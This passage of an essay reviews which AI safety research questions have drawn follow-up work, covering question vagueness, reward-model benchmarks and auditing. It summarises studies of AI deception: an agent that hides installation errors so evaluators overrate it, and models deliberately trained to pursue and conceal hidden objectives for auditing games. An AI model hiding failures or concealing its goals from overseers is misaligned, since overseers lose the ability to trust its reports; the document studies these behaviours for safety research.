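Reaching 17% of the priorities also doesn't require much research, since about 98 projects scattered at random over all 525 would do it. The actual pattern was probably not random, because priorities near the top of a list were more likely to lead to funded research. But Tatum tested many characteristics, so some associations could have appeared by chance.

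The 17% rate may understate how much follow-up work exists because records are incomplete. In *More than a Top 10*, Staley and Crowe (2019) interviewed 20 people who had worked with the alliance's partnerships or their priorities, and noted that not every partnership tracks research on its list. They also warned that funders and researchers may use the priorities to justify work they had already planned, so the rate may overstate how much follow-up work the lists caused.

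Follow-up can be far higher when the people who write the list also do the research. A network of children's emergency departments in the UK and Ireland collected 60 questions from its members, published its first research priorities in 2015, and built its research programme around those priorities. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* reports that multi-centre studies have since addressed most of them, though this is the network's assessment of its own work.

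Broad questions also tend to attract research. In *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, Jucker, Wintle and colleagues followed up a 2009 list and estimated that the questions had an average of 53 relevant review articles each. Some questions got far more attention than others.

Jucker and colleagues identified 21 "knowledge gaps", questions with above-average relevance but a below-average number of reviews. Some questions would fit this definition however much research people did. If relevance and research effort were unrelated, roughly 25 of the 100 questions would qualify, and the weak positive correlation they found would reduce that to about 20. By July 2016, 229 publications had cited the list, 70 of them to justify research on its topics.

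None of these rates applies directly to the survey. Clinical trials are slow and need patients, whereas some language-model experiments take a student a few months, so follow-up work should appear faster. On the other hand, the alliance's partner organisations encourage funders to pay for research on their priorities, an advantage that most academic lists lack. Still, the medical evidence makes it unsurprising that many listed questions get no study within several years, even when the list has institutional support.

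### Answers that nobody has matched to the question

A question can also look neglected because nobody has connected it to an existing answer. *Setting the top 10 priorities for obesity and weight-related research (POWeR)* describes an exercise in which people repeatedly submitted questions that the organisers had to exclude because published research had already answered them. The best-documented example comes from mathematics.

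The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems in scattered papers and books. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, runs a website that collects them and labels each one, roughly, as "open" or "solved". On 31 October 2025, 685 of its 1,105 problems were marked "open", according to Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke's chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025).

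The label "open" had caused some confusion earlier that month. On 12 October, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck posted that the company's GPT-5 Pro model had "solved" problem 339 by finding a 20-year-old solution. Sellke then reported that GPT-5 had done the same for ten problems listed as open. Based on this, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, claimed in a post he later deleted that the model had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. On his site, "open" means only that he knows of no paper that solves the problem.

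The finding was real, though Weil misdescribed it. Sawhney and Sellke, who ran the searches, explain that an "open" label roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched online for a published solution and didn't find one. They add that mathematicians have wasted effort on problems that someone had already solved.

Other problems were also listed as open after they had been solved. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems on the site went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, some of them years after the actual solution. *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025) raises the question of whether other Erdős problems "were solved before they were posed". The same thing has happened outside the Erdős problems. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a newer collection of open problems, lost a group theory entry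 when a second check showed that the answer was already in the literature.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often existing work on a problem is overlooked. Its figures cover AI results on Erdős problems that involved little human help and had no known comparable literature at first. People later found such literature for 24 problems, and had found none for 57. If no problem appears in both groups, about 30% of these apparently new results had a precedent. But AI made progress on all of these problems, so they may be easier than the rest of the list and more likely to have an old solution.

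Other Erdős problems really were open, but only because few people had paid attention to them. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, write that many of the problems AI solved were obscure and forgotten until the website popularised them, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Notable exceptions include the unit distance conjecture. Still, a problem can evidently stay open for decades without being especially hard, as one would expect if people have little attention to divide among many problems.

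A survey question that seems untouched may have been studied in work that a search missed, just as an Erdős problem listed as open may already have been solved. The literature on the survey's questions is much younger and mostly online, so it is easier to search. But relevant studies can be harder to recognize, because a study of a broad safety question may use different terms and answer only part of it, while Erdős problems are usually stated precisely.

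Imperfect searches also cause the most errors for the questions with the fewest papers. In the earlier hypothetical list, 170 unpopular questions share 85 papers. If a search has a 70% chance of finding any given paper, it will almost never miss all the papers on a popular question. But about 120 of the unpopular questions will look untouched when only 103 are, so 17 will be mislabeled. A second, independent search of the same quality would reduce that number to about five.

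## Vague framing

One group of questions may draw far less work than another because its questions are worded too loosely to work on. Chance and incomplete searches can make some questions look neglected, but they don't explain such a large difference between groups.

A researcher who takes a question from a list has to turn it into a claim that could be false, choose a measurement that bears on the claim, and decide what result would count as an answer. For example, Casper and colleagues write that it is unclear to what extent RLHF causes sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever its user believes. A researcher could turn this into the claim that RLHF makes a model more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user disagrees. They would measure how often the same model does so before and after RLHF, and could accept a difference that repeats across several models as an answer.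 With a vaguer question, settling on a claim may take longer than running the experiment. If vagueness explains why some questions were neglected, it is because researchers see this extra work and choose another topic.

### Three faults in the wording

Anwar and colleagues describe their questions as "concrete" but also as "fairly open-ended". Many of the questions have at least one of three faults.

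Two of the questions rely on terms that the survey doesn't define precisely. Question 9 is how to understand differences in the "shape" of human and model capabilities. The survey illustrates the idea, noting for instance that GPT-4 counted less accurately when the right answer was an uncommon number such as 83 than when it was a common one such as 100, a pattern nobody would expect in a person. But it doesn't define shape in a way that would let a researcher say how different two shapes are. Part of Question 64 is whether there are useful "knobs" for trading safety against performance. Anwar and colleagues suggest two, limiting what a model knows and limiting what it can act on, so the hard part is deciding what "useful" means.

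Of the 29 numbered items in the survey's challenges on capabilities, multi-agent safety and safety-performance trade-offs, 20 contain more than one question, and the 29 items contain 54 questions in total. Question 66 covers what the axes of safety and performance are, which of them conflict, which conflicts matter most, and whether the conflicts form clusters. A good study of one conflict would leave most of this question unanswered. But extra questions can help when they narrow a broad opening question to something a researcher could test.

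A question about how to improve a method is vague if it sets no target. Question 69 begins with how to improve methods for detecting harmful training data, so any gain is a partial answer and none settles the question. A target would limit how much harmful text a filter may miss and how much harmless text it may wrongly remove. Question 74 also begins with how to make a technique, pretraining with human feedback, more effective, but Anwar and colleagues then suggest an experiment that researchers could start on, which is to replace the good/bad labels with finer scores for helpfulness and harmlessness.

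### When do two tasks use the same capability?

Question 17 is whether researchers can formalise statements like "the model is using the same capability when performing these two tasks". A model that does well on two benchmarks may be using one ability for both, so evaluators who credit it with two may be overcounting. If evaluators could recognise such cases, they could run one test and skip the other. The second half of the question is about reducing testing in this way.

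Question 17 is vague because Anwar and colleagues offer three ways to understand the word "capability", and each gives the question a different meaning. Suppose a model adds correctly both when the numbers are digits (37 + 45) and when they appear in a story about apples.

- On the *domain* view, a capability is a function g that the model f reproduces over some set of inputs A, written f|A ≈ g. The two tasks use the same capability if A includes both digits and apples. But the researcher chooses g. Without further restrictions, g could add numbers on some inputs and translate French on others, and then any two tasks the model does well would count as one capability.
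- On the *internal computations* view, a capability is a function that some part of the network, called a circuit, carries out. The tasks use the same capability if one circuit does the adding in both. Somebody still has to decide what to conclude when two circuits share only some of their parts.
- On the *latent factors* view, which comes from psychological testing, researchers give many models many tasks and look for hidden variables that explain the differences in scores. Tasks that depend on the same variable share a capability. This describes a population of models, so it can't show what one model is doing with the apples. Two tasks may also go together only because larger models are better at both.

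Three careful studies of the adding model could therefore give three different answers without contradicting each other. Anwar and colleagues foresaw this problem and urged researchers to state which conception they are using. Their question 10, on formalising and comparing the three conceptions, probably has to be answered first.

Question 17 is reasonably worded, since a question that seeks a definition can't supply one. Its second half also gives a rough criterion for success, which is that a good definition should let evaluators skip some of their tests. Researchers were already making claims of this kind before the survey came out. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Merullo and others when they warn about counting one capability twice.

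No one has documented a search for direct studies of question 17, so it is only a candidate for the label "untouched". A direct study, if one exists, is most likely to be found in research on circuits that a model reuses across tasks, the subject of question 19.

### When evaluators see only part of what happened

One informal entry in the RLHF catalogue did lead to a precise study. The entry is a single paragraph about evaluators who lack some of the information they need, as when the robotic hand only appeared to reach for the object. It contains no explicit question or proposed experiment. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) turned the problem into a formal model in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

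Let s be everything that happens during one attempt at a task, and let G(s) be its true total reward. The evaluator sees only o, such as a log file, and assigns a probability B(s | o) to each thing that might have happened. The evaluator's estimate of the reward is

(B·G)(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

summed over every possible s. The evaluator prefers o to o′ with probability σ(β[(B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)]). Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β measures how reliably the evaluator picks the attempt that looks better.

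Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen s itself. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and no randomness in what the evaluator sees, RLHF trains the model to maximise how good its attempts look to the evaluator instead of how good they are.

In one of their examples, an agent has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can now try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on the graphics card. The total becomes 11 if the installation succeeds and −4 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, which lowers the total after a failure to −5. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the driver.

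Suppose the installation works half the time, and an evaluator who sees that log thinks a hidden failure and an early stop are equally likely. A hidden failure then appears to be worth 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2, better than the −4 for an honest failure. The table gives the average values for this case and for one where the installation rarely works and the evaluator is very suspicious.

| After installing the driver, the agent... | True value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Apparent value | True value (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Apparent value |
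|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the 50% case, RLHF selects the agent that hides errors because the evaluator rates it highest, at 4.5, even though logging the errors is worth more. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the evaluator overestimates the agent more than they would the best policy, so the agent scores higher. RLHF would avoid this here only if the evaluator were more than five-sixths sure that a missing message meant a hidden failure.

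An evaluator who is too suspicious causes a different problem. In the 10% case the agent should stop, but stopping looks so much like a cover-up that RLHF favours openly attempting an installation that will probably fail. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the agent gives up value to keep the evaluator from underestimating it.

The main theorem is that at least one of these two failures must occur whenever RLHF picks a policy that looks better than a truly best policy but is worth less. The proof uses the fact that a policy's apparent value minus its true value equals the evaluator's average overestimate minus their average underestimate. This difference must be larger for the policy RLHF picks, so the evaluator must overestimate that policy more than the best one or underestimate it less. The result also covers direct preference optimisation.

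Lang and colleagues show that a developer can sometimes correct for the evaluator's limited view. But even a developer who knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly can't distinguish two reward functions that have the same averages under those beliefs. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average of the two rewards. In four simulated settings, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A version that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

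This complicates the catalogue's "tractable" label. If a developer can't show evaluators what they are missing, their feedback may lack the necessary information, so a better learning method may not help.

The researchers could write down the simulated evaluators' beliefs. Real people don't hold a probability for every state of a complicated computer system, as Lang and colleagues acknowledge, so the theory doesn't yet give a chatbot developer a ready-made fix. Still, a reader can see what the researchers proved, what they assumed and what remains to be done.

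The study is follow-up work, but it is only weak evidence of uptake. Lang and colleagues cite the catalogue for its brief discussion of the problem but don't credit it as their reason for doing the work. They also cite earlier research on the same problem, and Anca Dragan co-wrote both papers.

The catalogue's wording was loose, but Lang and colleagues supplied the definitions of belief, overestimation and underestimation themselves. Earlier work had already established what RLHF can learn from an evaluator who sees everything, so they could start there and change that one assumption. Anyone starting on question 17 has three rival starting points and no agreed theory. Having a theory to build on may matter more than how the entry is worded, but a single pair of questions can't settle this, especially when the outcome of one question was known before the pair was chosen.

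### A broad question and a precise one on the same subject

In the conservation list that Jucker and colleagues followed up, broad questions tended to attract more research, the opposite of what we would expect if vagueness kept researchers away. Almost any paper on the subject bears on a broad question. Suppose a broad question covers ten narrow ones, each with an independent 30% chance of drawing a study. The chance of at least one study is 97%, so the broad question will almost always look active, even though on average seven of the ten narrow questions have no studies.

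Question 57 has a broad part and a precise part. Both concern correlated failure, in which many agents go wrong on the same cases, perhaps because they run on the same underlying model. The broad part is how to evaluate and improve agents' robustness to such failures. The precise part is whether an effective way to do this is quality-diversity finetuning, which is further training that rewards a model for producing solutions that are both good and different from one another. The precise part names a treatment and an outcome, so it has a yes-or-no answer once there is a standard for "effective".

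Researchers have made a lot of progress on measuring correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against the one-third expected from random guessing. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, against an expected 13%. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

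Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms decided independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, around 20% got none.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) later found a similar pattern on a specialised subject. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but voting couldn't identify which model was right.

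In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked at which kinds of diversity go with fewer shared failures. They measured how much structure 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts had in common by compressing pairs of answers together, after adjusting for the characters they contained. They compared this with the models' errors on ten separate benchmarks. Pairs of models whose answers shared less structure had fewer errors in common, even after controls for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average rank correlation was a modest −0.22, but the correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks. Difference in meaning had no clear relationship with shared failures when they controlled only for accuracy.

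These studies examine models answering questions, not agents carrying out tasks, so they address the broad part of question 57 only indirectly. They also compare existing models. None trains a model for diversity and checks whether its failures become less correlated, which the precise part of the question requires.

Several papers on finetuning come close to this question. *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025) trained several agents in distinct roles, which kept their answers diverse and improved their accuracy over repeated rounds of training. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning method for quality and diversity, partly in response to evidence that different models give very similar answers to open-ended prompts. But agents can give more varied answers overall and still fail on the same cases.

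*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports a result that is closer to a measure of shared failure. Its method, Darling, rewards answers that are good and differ in meaning, and it raised pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds half the time, two independent attempts both fail 25% of the time, but two attempts that always fail together both fail 50% of the time. A higher pass@k can therefore mean that failures overlap less. But Darling also made single attempts more accurate, which would raise pass@k by itself. Differences in meaning also had no clear link to shared failures in Tieman and Markou's comparison, though they compared separate models, so their finding may not apply to repeated attempts by one model.

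A single search of preprints up to October 2026 found no paper that tests whether quality-diversity finetuning reduces correlated failures, but this is weak evidence that nobody has studied the question. A direct test looks feasible. A team could finetune one set of agents for quality alone and another for quality and diversity, then compare how often the agents in each set make the same mistake. The two sets would need to be equally accurate, because accuracy and correlated errors tend to rise together.

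If the search is right, the precise part of question 57 went unanswered while researchers worked on the broad part, which is the opposite of what the vagueness explanation predicts. One other possible reason for the gap is that large-scale measurements of correlated errors only appeared in 2025, so researchers have had little time to use them in training experiments.

### Recognising an answer

Vagueness causes more obvious problems when someone tries to find out what became of a question. An auditor who gives question 57 a single status would probably mark it as active and overlook the missing finetuning experiment. Two auditors of question 17 could read the same paper about a reused circuit and disagree on whether it counts, because they define "capability" differently. They would disagree much less about Lang and colleagues' theorem.

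These cases suggest that vagueness mainly prevents people from telling whether a question was answered, and does less to prevent the work itself. It could still deter newcomers, the survey's main audience. A first-year graduate student might find it harder to supply a missing definition than Lang and colleagues' team, which included the established researchers Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan.

Measuring how much vagueness deters researchers would require rating the wording of many questions before searching for studies of them. Even then, the search would be least reliable for the vague questions. A strict searcher might reject relevant papers for using a different definition, which would make vague questions look more neglected than they are. A lenient searcher might count any paper on the topic and so overstate how much they have been studied.

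## Questions with no way to measure progress

Even a precisely worded question is hard to work on when nobody can tell a better answer from a worse one. A researcher with a new method can't show that it is an improvement, and the next researcher doesn't know which method to build on. If this discourages researchers, a neglected question should attract work once someone finds a way to score the answers.

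### How a score attracts researchers

The process starts when someone publishes a benchmark, a shared test with a fixed set of items, the correct answer to each (the ground truth) and a scoring rule. Anyone can run a method on the test and get a score, so teams that have never spoken can compare results even if their methods are quite different. Newcomers can aim to beat the best score so far, and if they do, they have a result to publish. As scores approach the maximum, the test stops separating good methods from very good ones, so somebody publishes a harder test and the process repeats. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, credits benchmarks such as ImageNet, a test of image recognition, with making results in mainstream AI publicly comparable.

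*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) shows how easy it is to compare methods when a benchmark exists. Its new reward model averaged 93.6 on a benchmark called RewardBench, against 93.1 for the best rival, though half a point may not matter to people training chatbots. The researchers took the baseline scores from an earlier paper, so they could claim an improvement without testing those models again.

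Without ground truth, researchers can't measure progress on a question. They can still publish, but each team has to argue for its own standard of success, and readers can't rank the results. A team can also score answers against a substitute, such as whether people like them, but a method may then score higher without getting better at the original task.

### Putting a score on reward models

Reward models are difficult and expensive to evaluate, a problem that Casper and colleagues labeled tractable. Developers usually train a reward model because they don't know the true reward function, so they can't compare the two directly. Instead, they use the reward model to train a language model and then judge the language model's output. This takes a whole training run, and the result may also depend on the algorithm, the amount of computing and many other choices. The method is also somewhat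 circular, because the reward model learned from human approval and developers use human approval to judge the result, so the same mistakes can affect both.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that needs far fewer resources. Its main part has 2,985 items, each with a prompt and two answers, one of which is verifiably better, such as working code paired with buggy code. The reward model scores each answer separately and gets the item right if the better answer scores higher, so guessing gets 50%. Earlier test sets relied on evaluators' preferences, and disagreement among evaluators limited accuracy to between 60% and 70%. Lambert and colleagues instead chose pairs with a verifiable difference, which gave them ground truth for part of a problem that seemed to have none.

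RewardBench tested more than 80 reward models, and the best scored 89.0. But it doesn't measure how well a reward model guides the training of a language model.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) did test it, using nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores. The language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the team made a preference dataset by pairing its top-scoring answer to each prompt with another of the 16. They then trained a copy of the language model on each dataset by direct preference optimisation and put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models.

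After 12,190 votes, four of the nine trained models ranked slightly below the model they had started from, though by margins small enough to be noise. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-ranked of the nine. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce lower-ranked models.

Frick and colleagues built their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), from 16,038 earlier votes and a set of questions with checkable answers. Its scores correlated with the Chatbot Arena results at up to 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the team gave most weight to each reward model's weakest categories, perhaps because a language model in training can exploit any weakness. But with only nine reward models, a single correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual test. The team also compared many measures, so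 the best one would probably have a lower correlation on nine new reward models.

### RewardBench 2 and its successors

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the original RewardBench. The reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gets only 25%. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts come from real chatbot conversations that no earlier benchmark had used. The six subjects include factual accuracy, mathematics and following exact instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Another subject is ties, where a question has more than one correct answer. For example, a model asked to name a colour of the rainbow could say "red" or "green", and a good reward model should rank both above a wrong answer without strongly preferring either.

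Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. The highest average score was 84.1, and the same model scored 66.3 on following exact instructions.

Malik and colleagues then checked how well the scores predict a reward model's performance in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks which one to use, with no further training. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and performance was 0.87.

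The benchmark was much worse at predicting the results of training. The team trained a language model with each of 17 reward models using PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm from the poisoning experiments. Low-scoring reward models gave worse results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well, and some of the top-scoring ones barely helped. Results fell sharply when the team had built the reward model from a different starting model than the language model's, or had trained it on prompts unlike those used in the PPO run. Other benchmarks had the same problem.

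This partly answers a question in the catalogue about which choices in policy training most affect the evaluation of a reward model. At least in these experiments, the match between the reward model and the language model mattered more than a difference of many points on the benchmark.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests another reason why good scores can mislead. The team studied reward models that write out a reason before choosing an answer. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored 87.9 and 88.5 on a version of RewardBench 2 that compares answers in pairs. The team then used each to train the same language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

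RRM-32B often chose the better reply for an unsound reason. In the paper's example, a user is upset about a failed presentation. A reward model might correctly prefer the kinder reply but give the reply's bullet points as its reason. A language model trained on this judgement may learn to write bullet points. Among the pairs where the two reward models chose correctly, RRM-32B gave an unsound reason 36.7% of the time and Qwen3-14B 20.1%.

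Lai and colleagues therefore scored reward models on how often they made the right choice for the right reason. This score had a correlation of 0.92 with the trained language model's performance, compared with 0.38 for the right choice alone. These figures come from only a few reward models, including several that the team had trained, so one very bad training run could change them a lot. The ground truth is also less solid than it looks, because another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them. Gemini also got the best score when the team tested it, which is unsurprising given its role in the grading, though the team checked Gemini's judgements against those of human annotators.

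| Test | What counts as a success | How it relates to the trained model's performance |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (Lambert and colleagues) | Scoring the better of two answers higher | Negative correlation among nine strong reward models |
| PPE (Frick and colleagues) | Agreeing with people's votes or identifying correct answers | Correlation of up to about 0.8 with the same nine |
| RewardBench 2 (Malik and colleagues) | Picking the correct answer out of four | Identifies poor reward models but doesn't separate the decent ones |
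| Check of reasons (Lai and colleagues) | Making the right choice for the right reason | Correlation of 0.92 among a few reward models |

Researchers keep adding tests for particular abilities. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models follow individual users' preferences, and compares its rankings with results from best-of-N sampling and PPO. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists a benchmark for long documents. But the central problem is still the relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the trained model's performance, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes as "poorly understood".

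### Did the benchmark come before the interest?

A benchmark may appear because a subject is already popular, in which case the benchmark didn't cause the popularity. People were building reward models before RewardBench. Several of the models that Lambert and colleagues tested, including UltraRM, Starling and PairRM, date from 2023.

Evaluating reward models was a much smaller subject. Lambert and colleagues wrote that relatively little work had been done on it, and cited a few direct analyses from 2023, including one that found a strong link between an answer's length and its reward. Fifteen months later, Malik and colleagues compared their new benchmark with Lambert and colleagues' benchmark and six other text-only ones. They also cited tests for images, web agents and step-by-step reasoning.

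RewardBench came after researchers became interested in building reward models but before most of the work on evaluating them. That order fits the idea that scores attract researchers, but it is not strong evidence, because research on language models was growing quickly anyway and some of the later benchmarks would probably have appeared without the first. The catalogue's influence is even harder to see. Neither Frick and colleagues nor Lai and colleagues cite it, so their papers count as follow-up work but not as evidence that the catalogue prompted it.

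### How complete must an explanation be?

Question 113 in the LLM-safety survey has no comparable test. It concerns models that explain their reasoning in ordinary language so that people can check it. Anwar and colleagues ask how complete these explanations must be to avoid alignment failures in practice, given that fuller explanations take longer to check. They also ask whether evaluators could request more detail from a model where they need it.

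Suppose 1% of a model's actions are harmful, and a reviewer has time to read short explanations of 1,000 actions or long explanations of 200. If short explanations reveal 60% of the harmful actions, the reviewer will catch about six out of ten. If long ones reveal 90%, the reviewer will catch about 1.8 out of two. The reviewer therefore catches more harmful actions with short explanations. But if one missed action could be disastrous, the developer may need long explanations and five times as many reviewers to cover the same 1,000 actions.

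All these percentages are invented. To get real ones, a researcher would have to measure the share of harmful actions that reviewers miss at each level of completeness in the explanations. That requires a set of actions for which somebody already knows whether each action was harmful and what its explanation left out.

Even completeness is hard to measure, because nobody has a full list of the model's real reasons and so nobody can calculate what share of them an explanation includes. Anwar and colleagues mention explaining at least 95% of the variation in a model's behaviour, but say no method can yet do this efficiently and faithfully for complex tasks. Meeting that standard still would not settle question 113. If an agent takes 1,000 steps and one of them sends a password to a stranger, an explanation of the other 999 is 99.9% complete but useless for safety. Navaie similarly argues that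 a benchmark score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed.

Question 102 in the survey is about benchmarks that test whether interpretability methods give faithful explanations, and question 103 is about checking whether written reasoning is faithful. Progress on these would help, but an explanation can be entirely accurate and still omit the reason that mattered.

Alignment failures in practice are also hard to measure because serious ones should be rare. If reviewers check n independent actions and find none harmful, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 actions without a failure, and the reviewers would have to be sure they hadn't missed one.

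The check of reasons by Lai and colleagues comes close to part of what is needed. They extract the decisive factors from a reference explanation, check whether the reward model's explanation includes them, and relate the result to what happens after training. But the reference explanation gives the reasons that should decide a case, which may not be the ones that influenced the reward model. They also measure the outcome with tests of ability and do not count alignment failures.

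As with question 17, nobody has documented a search for direct studies of question 113. The question alone would also be a poor test of the measurement explanation, because it is vague as well as hard to score. A researcher has to define both "completeness" and "alignment failures in practice" before measuring either.

### Making ground truth by planting a fault

Question 90 in the survey once had the same difficulty. Anwar and colleagues ask how to uncover a model's faults when its developers have trained it to hide them. If an investigator finds no faults in an ordinary model, nobody knows whether the model has none or the investigator missed them.

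Researchers can get around this by planting a fault in a model themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere gave a model a hidden objective: to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, even if users wouldn't want it. They first trained it on documents describing supposed errors in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors and to conceal its objective. The model also exploited other errors from the documents that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just the specific behaviors it was trained on.

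Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. Their methods included searching the training data, getting the model to reveal information through unusual prompts, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data.

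This directly follows up on question 90, but three successes out of four on a single model don't give a reliable success rate. The training data also contained documents describing the errors that the model exploited, and people investigating a naturally occurring fault might not find such helpful documents.

*AuditBench* (2026) addresses the problem of relying on one model. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, that it doesn't admit to when asked. An AI investigator then examined the models with different sets of tools, and the team compared the tools by how often the investigator succeeded. Some tools that worked well by themselves didn't help the investigator much. Similarly, a reward model's high score on a separate test doesn't guarantee good results in training.

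Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than faults that arise in ordinary training, so a tool that finds them could still miss natural ones. But developers have little reason to trust a tool that fails to find planted faults. Models with planted faults could also help test methods for removing capabilities that a developer doesn't know about.

A team could also provide the missing measurement for question 113, at least for planted faults. They would train a model to act on a hidden objective in some cases and not in others, and record which were which. They would then have the model explain its actions at several lengths, give each length to a different group of reviewers who don't know about the objective, and count the harmful actions each group missed. They would also need to check that the objective caused the actions they attribute to it. The experiment wouldn't give one level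 of completeness that is safe for every model, but it would replace the invented percentages with measured ones.

### Work drawn to whatever has a score

If scores attract researchers, they can attract them to the wrong work. Ren, Basart and colleagues make a version of this argument in *Safetywashing* (2024), a term they use for presenting ordinary improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety.

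Researchers collected many language models' scores on standard tests of ability, such as mathematics and general knowledge. They combined these into a single capability score for each model using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test results that captures the most variation between models. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and the models' results on each of several safety benchmarks. A high correlation means that more capable models also tend to score better on that safety benchmark.

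Scores correlated strongly with general capability on several well-known benchmarks, including ones about ethical judgement and avoiding common misconceptions. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models tended to look less safe. The choice of measure also mattered for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, also rewards accuracy and so improves with capability, while a measure of calibration alone correlated much less with it. Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers report these correlations and design safety benchmarks whose scores won't automatically rise as models improve generally.

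A benchmark can be relevant to safety even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. A model that repeats fewer medical myths is safer for its users even if it improved only because it is larger. The correlation is more useful for deciding where to put research effort, since a problem that shrinks with every new model may need less dedicated work. The correlation would weaken if developers found a training method that improves honesty without improving anything else.

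Navaie worries instead that average scores of any kind are a poor guide to rare disasters. He looked for worst-case or adversarial results in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found them in four. None of the ten cited an independent check of its main claim. He coded the papers alone, and with a sample this small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as about 28%.

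The reward-model benchmarks fit the safetywashing argument fairly well. Malik and colleagues found that larger reward models scored better, and that scores on mathematics depended overwhelmingly on the underlying model. The tasks behind their 0.87 correlation covered mathematics, coding, factual recall and following instructions, but included no dedicated safety test. Frick and colleagues used people's votes, the same kind of approval that Casper and colleagues warned about. Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other people's reward models than for their own, and suggest this may be because developers had tuned those models to the first version.

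Measurement alone may not explain the work on reward models, because any company that trains a chatbot with RLHF can use a better reward model to improve its product, whether or not it cares about safety. An answer to question 113 has a less obvious commercial use. Auditing games are probably better evidence that a way to score answers can lead researchers to take up a neglected question, because there was no similar commercial demand for work on hidden objectives when researchers began planting them in models.

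## Questions that need access to frontier models and their training data

In Anthropic's auditing game, the only team that failed to find the hidden objective was the only one without the model's weights and training data. One failure is weak evidence, but outsiders who study a company's most capable models usually lack them too. Some listed questions may have gone unanswered because interested researchers couldn't get these materials.

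### Kinds of access

A developer can give outsiders some kinds of access and withhold others. The table matches each kind of access with a listed question that needs it. The numbered questions come from Anwar and colleagues, and the question about instructions comes from Casper and colleagues.

| Access | A listed question that needs it | Comes with the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Queries: sending prompts and reading the answers | 86: how to allow for a model's sensitivity to the wording of a prompt | Yes |
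| Activations: the numbers inside the network as it runs | 105: how far models encode concepts linearly | Yes |
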